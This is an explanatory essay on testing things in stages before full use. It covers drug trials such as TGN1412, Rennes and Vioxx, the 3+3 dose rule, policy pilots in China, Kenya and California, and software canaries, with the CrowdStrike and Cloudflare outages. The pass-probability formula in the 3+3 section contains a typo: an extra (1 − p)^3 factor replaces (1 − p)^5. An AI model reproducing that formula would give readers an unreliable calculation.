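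The Royal Statistical Society proposed treating volunteers in pairs, one with the drug and one with a placebo, and leaving a "proper interval" before the next pair. Six pairs would need five intervals, so with a day between pairs, treating the first group would have taken six days instead of 70 minutes. The working party saw no compelling reason to treat volunteers together apart from speed, cost, convenience and somewhat less variable measurements.

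The trial's staff had followed the approved plan. Cytokine release was a known possibility, but the company had described it as a low risk. The regulator's medical assessor did not question the gaps. After the disaster, commentators said that serious harm in first human trials was rare, but most of their evidence came from conventional chemical drugs. The British regulator had approved only 40 first trials of monoclonal antibodies since May 2004. Even if none of the 40 had caused serious harm, that record would have been consistent with a rate of up to about 7 percent, by the rule of three.

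### Sentinel dosing and stopping rules

After the trial, the British government appointed an expert group, which recommended giving the first dose of a higher-risk drug to one person and waiting for any reaction (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). This practice is called sentinel dosing. European regulators issued their first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007. The current version, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), took effect in February 2018. The agency expects developers to use a sentinel in every group, including those at higher doses, unless they can justify an exception. How long they wait depends on how quickly the drug acts and how uncertain its effects are.

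A single sentinel is good at catching a reaction that affects everyone, like the one to TGN1412. If a reaction affects one person in ten, the sentinel misses it nine times out of ten. Sentinel dosing therefore protects mainly against a dose that is far too high, and developers still need to watch the rest of the group.

The agency also asks for unambiguous stopping rules. In a trial with healthy volunteers, dosing should stop if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused. A reaction counts as serious if, for example, it is life-threatening or puts the person in hospital. Dosing should also stop if two people in the same group have severe reactions that don't count as serious. The developer may not simply repeat a dose that triggered a rule against further increases.

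The agency lets developers base the first dose on the NOAEL, the MABEL or the dose they expect to be active, depending on how well they understand the target and how relevant the test animals are to humans. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the active dose, but such a low dose may be inappropriate for patients with a severe disease.

A trial allows only limited rollback. The agency recommends considering a slow infusion instead of a quick injection, because staff can stop an infusion if something goes wrong, although they cannot easily remove the drug already in the blood. Sims suggested splitting a dose over three days, with 10 percent on the first, 30 percent on the second and 60 percent on the third. A bad reaction on the first day would then involve only a tenth of the dose.

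### The Rennes trial

In January 2016 a drug trial in Rennes, France, killed one volunteer and injured others, although it had begun with low doses and increased them in stages. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocks an enzyme called FAAH, which breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports that single doses of up to 100 mg had caused no serious problems. The volunteers who were harmed were in the group taking repeated doses of 50 mg a day.

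*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes this as a possible threshold effect that the earlier data had not predicted. Each stage of a trial can reveal only the harms that occur under its conditions. A volunteer who took 50 mg a day for five days received 250 mg in total, and no earlier group had taken repeated doses that high.

The record of similar drugs was also falsely reassuring. According to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, hundreds of people have taken other FAAH inhibitors without such injuries. American and European regulators concluded that BIA 10-2474 caused harm through some mechanism other than blocking FAAH. The safety of the other drugs was good evidence that people could tolerate having FAAH blocked, but weak evidence about BIA 10-2474's other possible effects.

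The animal studies had given some warning. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a 2026 review, notes that several animals died in studies of the highest tolerable dose, and that some became weak and unsteady even at doses below the toxic level. The deaths are hard to interpret because researchers in these studies raise the dose until animals fall ill. The unsteadiness at lower doses looks more significant in hindsight, since the drug later damaged the volunteers' brains.

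The trial also continued after the first man fell ill. He went to hospital on the evening after his fifth dose, and the next morning the staff gave the other five men in his group another dose.

The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline because of the Rennes trial, according to a British regulator's talk summarised in *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. The revised version covers trials that combine single doses, repeated doses and other parts in one plan. Developers must set a maximum exposure in advance for each part, and healthy volunteers' exposure should generally not exceed the range in which the drug has its intended effect. Before moving to the next group, investigators should review all the earlier groups again, in case a problem appeared after the last decision. If a severe or serious reaction occurs, the company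 should inform investigators and participants before anyone takes another planned dose.

### Replacing animal tests

The TGN1412 case suggests that human cells can be a better guide than animals, and US rules now make them easier to use. In 2022 Congress ended a requirement, in force since 1938, that developers test drugs on animals before testing them in people. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) issued a rule replacing the term "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests", which also covers tests using human cells, organs-on-chips and computer models. The rule does not ban animal studies or lower the standard of evidence.

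Congress may require the FDA to carry out the 2022 law in full. The Senate passed a bill to do so in December 2025, and Ripon Advance's *House advances Carter’s bipartisan bill to reduce animal testing in drug development* (2026) reports that the House passed its own version in July. Both chambers must pass the same text before it can become law.

Tests on human cells are not necessarily a better safeguard than tests on animals. Attarwala notes that TGN1412 had passed laboratory tests on human white blood cells as well as tests on monkeys. Cells in a dish may lack whatever sets off the reaction in a whole body, just as the monkeys lacked the receptor on the relevant cells. Replacing one poor model with another still leaves the dangerous case untested, though using both would help if they missed different harms.

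### The 3+3 rule

In phase 1 cancer trials, investigators often look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, because traditional chemotherapy tends to work best near that dose. They also want to increase doses quickly, because a patient on a very low dose takes the risks of a trial with little hope of benefit. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* says that the target is often a dose at which 30 percent of patients have a severe side effect, known as a dose-limiting toxicity.

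Investigators most often use the 3+3 rule to decide when to increase the dose. They treat three patients at one dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next patients receive a higher dose. If one has a dose-limiting toxicity, the investigators treat three more at the same dose, and increase it only if none of these three is affected. If two or more patients at a dose are affected, the investigators stop increasing it and usually recommend a lower one.

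Let p be the true chance of a dose-limiting toxicity. A dose passes if none of the first three patients is affected, or if exactly one is and none of the next three are. The chance of passing is therefore

(1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^2(1 − p)^3

| True chance of toxicity | Chance that the dose passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule often errs in both directions. It passes a dose that severely harms half of patients about one time in six, and it fails a dose that severely harms only a tenth about one time in eleven. A trial that has to pass through five doses of the less harmful kind has only a 61 percent chance of getting past them all. The rule will almost never reveal that a drug kills one patient in a hundred.

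The rule makes these errors partly because it uses only the results at the current dose. Model-based designs, such as the continual reassessment method, use the results from every patient so far. Investigators first choose a curve that relates dose to toxicity. After each patient or group, they update the curve and give the next patients the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target.

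In a much simplified example, there are only two possible curves, and the investigators consider them equally likely. On the harsh curve, the middle dose harms 30 percent of patients and the high dose harms 50 percent. On the mild curve, they harm 10 and 30 percent. Suppose that three patients take the middle dose and none is harmed. The chance of this is 0.343 on the harsh curve and 0.729 on the mild one, so the probability of the harsh curve falls from 50 to 32 percent. The estimated toxicity is now 16 percent for the middle dose and 36 percent for the high dose. The next patients receive the high dose because its estimate is closer to the target of 30 percent. If one of the three had been harmed, the estimates would have been 23 and 43 percent, and the next patients would have received the middle dose.

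Statisticians overwhelmingly prefer designs of this kind, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*. The FDA considers them more likely to find the right maximum dose. But *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) found that the vast majority of phase 1 trials still used simple rules such as 3+3, perhaps only because these rules are easy to explain. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, which reviewed trials from 2020 to 2022, describes 3+3 as the most widely used rule of its type.

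Better statistics cannot reveal a harm that appears after the observation period. *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* notes that patients take many newer cancer drugs for much longer than chemotherapy, and that side effects may appear later. It discusses proposals to observe patients beyond the first treatment cycle, which would slow the trial.

### Harms that appear late

Later phases can also miss delayed harm. Fialuridine was an experimental treatment for hepatitis B that several animal species had tolerated at a hundred times the human dose. Attarwala describes a pilot study in which 43 patients took it for two or four weeks without apparent liver damage. In the 13th week of a phase 2 trial in 1993, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but others became ill afterwards. Five patients died, and two survived only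 because they received liver transplants.

Researchers later gave fialuridine to woodchucks infected with hepatitis B. The animals seemed well for the first eight weeks. Only from about week twelve did they begin to lose weight and show the same kind of cell damage. The earlier tests had been too short to detect this harm, and by the time it appeared in the trial, stopping the drug could no longer undo it.

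Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how a harm can go undetected in every trial phase before approval. The FDA approved it in 1999, after about 5,000 people had taken it in trials. The rule of three suggests that trials of this size should reveal any harm that affects more than about 1 person in 1,700, provided that people can recognise the harm from a single case. Rofecoxib caused heart attacks and strokes, which are common in older people anyway, so researchers could detect the harm only by comparing rates.

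A trial published in 2000 gave the first strong sign that rofecoxib might cause heart attacks. Among about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, 0.4 percent of those on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so its results alone could not show whether rofecoxib raised the risk or naproxen lowered it, and rofecoxib stayed on the market.

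The clearest evidence came from Merck's trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. It compared the drug with a placebo in about 2,600 people over a planned three years. People on rofecoxib had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 person-years, compared with 0.78 on the placebo. A trial needs about 3,400 person-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference. This one had slightly fewer, but it was much longer than most painkiller trials.

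Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, more than five years after its approval. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

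## Policy pilots and the step to full scale

Governments also try policies on a small scale before extending them to everyone. But a successful pilot is usually weaker evidence about the full programme than a successful drug trial is about later patients. A drug generally acts the same way in a patient's body however many other people take it, while the effect of a policy can depend on which officials carry it out, how much they want it to succeed, and how many other people it covers.

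### How a pilot works

The designers of a pilot first choose its sites, such as schools, cities or provinces. They also need a comparison group to separate the effect of the policy from what would have happened anyway. The safest way to form one is to assign sites or people to the policy at random, because the two groups then differ at the start only by chance. The designers must also decide how long to wait before measuring the results. Finally, they should settle in advance which results would lead the government to extend, change or drop the policy, because without such a rule the pilot has no gate before full scale.

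A pilot measures a policy's effect in the chosen sites, under the pilot's staff, while the rest of the country carries on as before. The government needs to know the effect everywhere, under ordinary staff, once the policy covers everyone. These two effects can be very different, and a larger sample does not necessarily narrow the gap. If the sites are unusual, adding more of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not correct for how those sites differ from the rest of the country.

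### China's experiments since 1980

China's government has run one of the largest programmes of policy pilots in the world. A ministry usually tries a policy at a few "experimentation points" and extends it to the whole country if it judges the trial a success. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, the economists Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 of these experiments between 1980 and 2020, which lasted two and a quarter years on average. They found that most sites were unrepresentative, that local officials made efforts during the experiments that nobody repeated later, and that the central government did not fully allow for either. The version they published in 2025 reaches the same conclusions.

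To judge the choice of sites, Wang and Yang compared average income in the places that took part with average income elsewhere, in the year before each experiment. The sites were richer in 80.7 percent of the experiments, compared with about half if they had been chosen at random. The income difference was statistically significant in 50.5 percent of the experiments, compared with about 10 percent under random choice. For example, China began its carbon trading trial in 2011 in five cities and two provinces, all among the most developed in the country, and extended it nationwide ten years later.

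Wang and Yang found slightly less bias towards richer places in the choice of sites for complex experiments than for simple ones. This weakens a reasonable defence of the practice, which is that richer places often have more capable administrations and so may give a policy a fairer test, especially if it is complicated. The bias was also greater when the government had set no timetable for extending the policy, which is presumably when it had the most to learn.

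They attribute nearly half of the bias to the interests of the people involved. Local politicians who took part in a successful experiment had a 22 percent higher chance of promotion, while those in a failed one gained nothing comparable. Ministries also favoured provinces where their minister had worked, assigning them 29 percent more experiments after the minister took office.

Local governments then worked unusually hard to make the experiments succeed. They spent about 5 percent more in the relevant area, such as agriculture or education, and the increase was larger where politicians had better prospects of promotion. When a policy went national, Wang and Yang found no such increase in the places that adopted it.

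If the central government knew all this, it could still have learned the right lesson by discounting the results. Wang and Yang tested whether it did by looking at sites that had good luck. Some counties received a windfall from land sales during an experiment because of their terrain and national interest rates, which had nothing to do with the policy. When a site's land revenue doubled in this way, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. When a site happened to get a new leader whose career incentives were one standard deviation stronger, the increase was 7.1 points. These effects are modest, but there would have been none if the government had fully corrected for luck and effort.

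On average, a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller in the rest of the country than in the pilot sites. If a pilot seemed to add one percentage point to growth, the government should have expected about a quarter of a point elsewhere. Part of this drop would probably have happened even with typical sites and ordinary effort, because a government that extends the policies with the best results will tend to choose some that did well only by luck.

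In one Chinese trial, later rounds corrected the impression given by the first. From 2003, China let some counties deal directly with their provincial governments on financial matters, instead of going through a city government. The first counties to take part were much richer than average, and richer counties grew faster under the reform. If the government had decided after two years, it would have seen mostly favourable evidence. Later rounds brought in poorer counties, whose economies did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that the reform would have had no net effect nationwide, with some counties gaining and others losing. The trial eventually covered more than 1,100 counties, and the government ended it in 2015 without extending it to the rest.

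Wang and Yang do not estimate whether China would have done better without experiments. Even a biased pilot may prevent a disaster. It is better at exposing bad policies than at confirming good ones, since a policy that fails in a rich city with eager officials will probably fail elsewhere too.

### When the implementer changes

Even a pilot run at typical sites can mislead if a different organisation runs the full programme. Charities and researchers run many pilots in poorer countries, and governments then adopt the ones that work.

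Contract teachers seemed to be a good candidate for expansion to a national scale. Schools hire them for a fixed term, pay them less than civil servants, and can decline to renew their contracts if they teach badly. Trials in several countries had found that they raised test scores at low cost. In 2009 Kenya's government announced a national programme. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) describe its pilot in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*. The pilot covered 192 schools in all eight provinces. They randomly chose 64 schools to receive a contract teacher through the Ministry of Education and 64 to receive one through World Vision, an international charity. The other 64 received none. The contract terms were the same in both programmes.

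After 17 months, World Vision's teachers raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pupil ahead of about 7 percent of the others. The ministry's teachers raised them by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Bold and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The administrative explanation is that the ministry visited its schools less often and paid its teachers later, and late pay was associated with smaller gains. The political explanation is that the government's plan to hire 18,000 contract teachers provoked the national teachers' union, which demanded permanent jobs at union wages for all of them. Teachers who expect a permanent job have less reason to worry about having their contract renewed. A small charity programme might never have provoked the union.

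The gap between the two programmes is less certain than these averages suggest. In a simple comparison of the final scores, the effects were 0.15 for World Vision and 0.12 for the ministry. The large difference appears only after adjusting for earlier scores, because the ministry's schools happened to start ahead. The adjustment is reasonable, but even with it, one of the two main estimates of the gap is not statistically significant at the usual level.

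World Vision worked in only a small fraction of Kenya's districts, so it could not have run the national programme, and the ministry eventually had to take over. Governments can sometimes run large programmes well, and Bold and colleagues cite large campaigns to treat children for intestinal worms. The effect of a tablet presumably depends much less than that of a teacher's contract on what the recipient expects the government to do next year.

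### Effects that appear only at scale

Sometimes a policy's results change simply because more people take part, even though the policy, the places and the organisation stay the same. In the late 1980s, Tennessee ran an experiment that randomly assigned young pupils to small or larger classes, and those in small classes learned more. Chingos (2012) notes in *Class Size and Student Outcomes* that state laws to reduce class sizes were especially popular after this result. California's programme, the most expensive state education reform in American history, cost the state more than $1 billion a year from 1996 and cut classes in the first four years of school from about 30 pupils to 20.

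Smaller classes need more teachers. *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2009) reports that the programme created 25,000 teaching posts in its first two years, and that schools gave many of them to people who had never taught or were not fully certified. Experienced teachers also left poor districts of Los Angeles for new posts in richer ones. The Tennessee experiment could not have revealed any of this, because it compared small and large classes with teachers of similar quality.

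Nearly every school in California took part, so Jepsen and Rivkin had no group of non-participating schools large enough for comparison. They relied instead on differences between grades in the same school and on changes from year to year.

| Change | Effect on maths scores | Effect on reading scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fewer pupils in the class | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| A first-year teacher instead of one with at least two years' experience | −0.10 | −0.07 |

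The effects are in standard deviations of schools' average scores. On average, a child who moved from a large class with an experienced teacher to a small class with a new teacher gained nothing.

Most children fared better than that. If the share of first-year teachers in a school rose by 30 percentage points, for example, the loss would be 0.30 × 0.10, or 0.03, and the school would still gain 0.07 in maths. The shortage was also temporary, and the share of inexperienced teachers nearly returned to its old level within a few years. California's programme probably did more good than harm, but it did less good than Tennessee's results had suggested, and the poorest schools suffered most of the harm.

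A small pilot in California would also have had almost no chance of detecting the problem. A pilot in 5 percent of the state's schools would have created about 1,250 posts, and those schools might have filled them all with experienced teachers. California did introduce the programme in stages, starting with the first and second grades, but it had no statewide tests until the 1997–98 school year, so it had no earlier scores for comparison and could not check the results before expanding to the next grades.

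A policy may also help some people by taking something from others. Suppose a city has a fixed number of job vacancies, and an agency helps half of the job seekers write better applications. Without the programme, 20 percent of all job seekers would have found a job. With it, 22 percent of those who receive help find one, but only 18 percent of the rest do. A trial that compares the two groups will show a gain of four percentage points, even though the programme has not changed how many people find jobs.

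To measure the true gain, researchers also need cities where nobody receives help. Let s be the share of job seekers who receive help, A their employment rate, B the rate among the others in the same city, and C the rate in cities without the programme. An ordinary trial measures A − B. The average gain for everyone is

s(A − C) + (1 − s)(B − C)

which is zero in the example.

In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a programme that helped educated young job seekers in France find work. They randomly set the share offered help at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent in each of 235 local labour markets, then randomly chose who received the offer. After eight months, unemployed people in the programme were significantly more likely to have found a stable job than those outside it. But these gains did not last, and they came partly at the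 expense of those left out, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit. An ordinary trial, with both groups in the same cities, would have overstated the benefit, because part of the difference between the groups would have come from harm to those left out.

### Small trials and selective publication

Some results shrink at full scale because they were exaggerated to begin with. There is good evidence of this for nudges, small changes such as a simpler letter or a reminder that influence people's choices without forbidding anything or significantly changing their financial incentives. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared 26 academic papers on nudges with 126 trials by two "nudge units" that work with American federal agencies and cities. The units shared the results of every trial they had run, including the unsuccessful ones.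 On average, the nudges in the academic papers increased the share of people who did what was encouraged, such as getting a vaccination, by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the units' nudges.

The median nudge in the published trials reached about 500 people, compared with 10,000 for the nudge units. A typical published trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 percentage points, while a typical nudge-unit trial had the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 percentage points.

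Small trials can produce exaggerated results. The effect that a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting is about 2.8 times the trial's standard error, the typical size of its random error. The standard error of the typical published trial was therefore about 2.25 points. A result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, here about 4.4 points. If the true effect of a nudge is 1.4 points, a trial of this size can show a significant benefit only if its estimate is at least three times the true effect.

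This would do little damage if researchers published every result, but DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial without a significant result had only about a one in ten chance of being published. In the final version of *RCTs to Scale*, they attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For instance, academic researchers more often dealt with people face to face, while the units usually sent letters or emails.

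Most of the gap therefore has little to do with scale. If a city copies a published nudge and gets a disappointing result, its officials may blame their own work when the original estimate was too high. DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the average effect of the units' nudges. The median guess was 4 points, nearly three times the actual effect, but people who ran nudges for a living guessed 1.95 points.

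### Designing better pilots

Each of these problems has at least a partial remedy. A government can choose sites at random, or at least choose them itself instead of asking for volunteers. In China, sites were more representative when the central government assigned them directly. Wang and Yang cite research that found little bias in where two international research networks ran their trials of cash payments and small loans. But random choice does not stop local officials from working harder during a trial. The government could remove their reward for a successful experiment, but officials might then not make the effort to try policies at all.

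The Kenyan pilot shows how to test whether the final implementer can do the job. If the researchers had worked only with World Vision, they would have reported a success. Because they gave the ministry its own randomly chosen schools, they could see the problem and look for its causes. They also tested several versions of the contract. The largest gain, 0.4 standard deviations, came from schools that offered higher pay and trained parents to supervise the teacher, though only 16 schools tried that combination.

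The economists Karthik Muralidharan and Paul Niehaus have argued that researchers should draw experimental sites from the whole population that the policy would cover, include far more people, and randomise whole districts or markets instead of individuals. Experiments on this scale are more likely to involve the officials who would run the full programme, and they may reveal shortages and displaced workers that a small trial would miss.

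A larger pilot also exposes more people to a policy that may be harmful, and is harder to abandon. A government can reduce this risk by starting with a few sites to check for direct harm, then moving to a few whole markets before extending the policy nationwide.

Even whole markets are too small to serve as trial units if people move between them. If California had tried smaller classes in a random tenth of its districts, those districts could have recruited experienced teachers from the others. This would have made the trial districts look better than they should, and the comparison districts worse. The state has to learn how a policy like this works at full scale while expanding it. California could have limited the number of new posts each year and watched the share of first-year teachers, which would have revealed a shortage of experienced teachers long before test scores did.

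### The politics of pilots

All these remedies assume that the government wants to learn from the pilot, but governments also use pilots for other purposes. In the 1940s, the Chinese Communist Party introduced land reform one region at a time because it could not yet do so everywhere. Today the central government turns some successful sites into "demonstration zones" and promotes their methods to the rest of the country. When a pilot goes badly, the ministry usually stops expanding it without announcing that it has failed, which may make it easier to stop.

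Officials' incentives to run pilots can also change. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) studied 3.7 million Chinese policy documents from 2004 to 2020 in *Laboratories of Autocracy*. Before 2013, local politicians who introduced more new policies had better chances of promotion. That advantage then disappeared, and politicians did better if they quickly carried out orders from Beijing. Policies from the centre also suited local conditions less well. Some provinces with little wind, for example, built wind farms that could not pay for themselves. Luo and colleagues estimate that such mismatches cost about 400 billion yuan in lost output. Their study is about central control in general rather than pilots, but it suggests that China's biased local experiments may still have been better than none.

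In democracies, too, officials often ignore what a trial has found. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with a nudge unit. The cities adopted the nudge in 27 percent of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, points out that even when a nudge seemed to have made things worse, cities adopted it 25 percent of the time. Yet an article for the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2023) notes that these cities belonged to a network already committed to using evidence. Habit seems to have mattered more, since cities were most likely to keep a nudge if they had tested it in a letter or message they were already sending.

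Some pilots are not meant to decide whether a policy goes ahead. In 31 percent of the Chinese experiments, the central government published a detailed timetable for national rollout before the trial began. Of these policies, 62 percent went national, compared with 36 percent of the others. Some of this difference is to be expected, since a government is more likely to set a timetable for a policy it already has good reason to trust. The timetables were not binding, because more than a third of these policies had still not gone national. Such a pilot can still help officials find practical problems, even if the decision to adopt the policy is not in doubt.

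The Kenyan pilot's results came too late to change even the details of the national programme. The pilot's teachers started work in June 2010, and the researchers tested the pupils in October 2011. In October 2010, under political pressure from outside the ministry, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers for the national programme. It gave them two-year contracts that schools could not renew, so teachers could not earn another contract by teaching well. In September 2011, a month before the tests, it made all 18,000 permanent.

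## Staged software rollout and rollback

Unlike Kenya's government, a software company rarely has to commit itself before its trial is over. It can send a change to a few computers, see within minutes how well they are working, and often restore the old version remotely. It often has reason to do this, because in Google's experience most incidents start with a release of new software or new settings.

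### A release, step by step

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects the traffic of many websites, releases new software several times a day. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the team responsible first writes down which measurements would show that the release has failed, how fast it should spread, and what to do if it fails. The new version then handles only the traffic of Cloudflare's own employees. If the measurements stay normal, it goes to a growing share of customers, starting with those who use the free service, so faults missed in the employee stage affect them before paying customers. If the measurements become abnormal, a system automatically restores the old version.

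Engineers call the first small group of machines to get a new release a canary. Google's engineers compare the canary with machines still running the old version. Comparing the same machines before and after the release would be riskier, since something else may have changed in the meantime. The engineers recommend using at most about a dozen measurements, preferably ones that reflect what users notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a poorer choice because it can rise without harming anyone. If the canary raises too many false alarms, engineers may start to ignore it.

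The team also has to decide how long to wait before each expansion. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* explains that Amazon starts with a single server or similar unit and then releases to groups of increasing size. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* reports that Amazon typically waits at least one hour after the single-server stage, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and at least two to four hours after each later group. Amazon's teams can also require a minimum number of uses, such as 100 requests of a certain type, because an hour without failures means little if hardly anyone has used the new version.

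There is little public evidence on how many failures canaries prevent. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze estimated canaries could prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice.

### How many uses a canary needs

The name "canary" is slightly misleading, because the birds succumbed to gas before the miners did, while a canary server is no more sensitive to a fault than any other server. It has to handle enough requests for the fault to appear. If a share p of requests fail, the chance of at least one failure in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula applies to rare injuries among a product's users.

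| Uses in the first stage | Fault in 1 use in 100 | Fault in 1 in 1,000 | Fault in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 30,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% |

A minimum of 100 requests therefore catches only quite common faults. A team needs about 30,000 requests to catch a one-in-10,000 fault, by the rule of three.

A busy service can collect that many requests quickly. If it handles 1,000 requests a second and sends 1 percent of them to the canary, the canary reaches 30,000 requests in 50 minutes. With 10 percent of the traffic, it takes five minutes. Either way, the fault spoils about three requests before the stage ends. But the smaller canary is safer if the fault takes time to develop, because a five-minute stage cannot reveal a crash that starts in the sixth minute.

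Engineers can also see failures without recognising that the new version has a fault, because the old version sometimes fails too. Suppose the old version fails on 1 request in 1,000, and the new version fails on an additional 1 in 10,000. In 30,000 requests, the engineers should expect 33 failures instead of 30, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. They would need about 800,000 requests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and the 1 percent canary would take 22 hours to receive that many.

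These calculations treat the canary's requests as a random sample of all requests. If a fault appears only with an unusual combination of settings that no customer in the canary uses, even a billion requests will not reveal it.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The company's Falcon software runs on customers' machines and looks for signs of intrusion. CrowdStrike released new versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company also sent out frequent updates to Falcon's detection rules without staging them. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress that CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 of these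 updates a day and had sent the faulty one "to all customers in one session" (House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024)).

The fault had been in the software since February, when CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how this mismatch got through several layers of testing. The test rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to look it up. An automatic checker examined every new rule before release, but it used the same 21-input definition.

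On July 19, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value for the 21st input. The software tried to read an entry that did not exist, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike had trusted the rule partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked. But those rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so their success gave no evidence that a rule using that input would work.

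CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services. The outage grounded flights, took television channels off the air and disrupted banks and hospitals (ABC News' *CrowdStrike executive apologizes to Congress for July global tech outage*).

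CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did little for those that had. Many of these crashed at each restart before they could download the corrected file. In *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), CrowdStrike told customers to start each affected machine in a special repair mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22, and by July 29, ten days after the error, about 99 percent of Windows machines running its software were back online. That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery.

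A canary would almost certainly have caught this fault, because a machine crashed the next time Windows reported activity on one of the channels. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rule to one in a thousand of the machines that crashed, 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases its rules in stages, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers decide when and where to install them. It has also added a feature that detects repeated crashes and switches the machine to a safe mode, according to CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO*. Microsoft announced in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) that security firms in its partner programme must release updates gradually and monitor the results.

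### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare had a similar gap. Its new software had to pass several gates, but changes to settings and data files reached the whole network within seconds.

One of these files lists the traits that help Cloudflare distinguish bots from human visitors. Cloudflare rebuilds the file every few minutes. On November 18, 2025, after engineers changed the access rights in a database, the file began to include duplicate entries. The program that reads the file had room for 200 traits, a seemingly generous safety margin over the usual 60 or so, but the duplicates pushed the file over the limit. The program crashed, although it could have rejected the file and kept using the old one. Cloudflare (2025) called the result its worst outage since 2019.

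The engineers had made the database change gradually, one part of the database at a time, but this made the failure more confusing. The file was good or bad depending on which part produced it, and each version went to every server. The entire network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, and the staff at first suspected an attack. If each new file had gone to only some of the servers, the engineers could have compared them with the rest and would probably have found the cause sooner. The errors began at 11:28, but the engineers were not confident that the file was the cause until 13:37. At 14:30 they sent out an older copy, and most services soon recovered.

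On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare began gradually releasing a change that let its firewall inspect more data in each request, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger amount, so they switched the tool off through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. This triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for many years. For about 25 minutes, websites that account for some 28 percent of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors (Cloudflare, 2025).

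The engineers had used an emergency switch for quickly disabling faulty rules. It had worked several times before, but nobody had applied it to this type of rule. An emergency switch is itself a change to the system and can contain faults like any other.

After the November outage, Cloudflare began building a system to release settings changes in stages, but had not finished it by December 5. It completed the system in spring 2026 and now releases most internal settings changes gradually, with automatic monitoring and rollback. A server that receives a file it cannot read should keep using the previous one. If it has no previous file, it should let visitors through without checking whether they are bots. Cloudflare expects the faulty November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

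### The cost of delay

Both companies released their software in stages but exempted some of the changes they made most often. They had a serious reason to do so, because customers have no protection against an attack until the rule that would detect it arrives. Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, told Congress that attackers were doing damage sooner and sooner after breaking into a system. Cloudflare sent out its bot file every few minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly.

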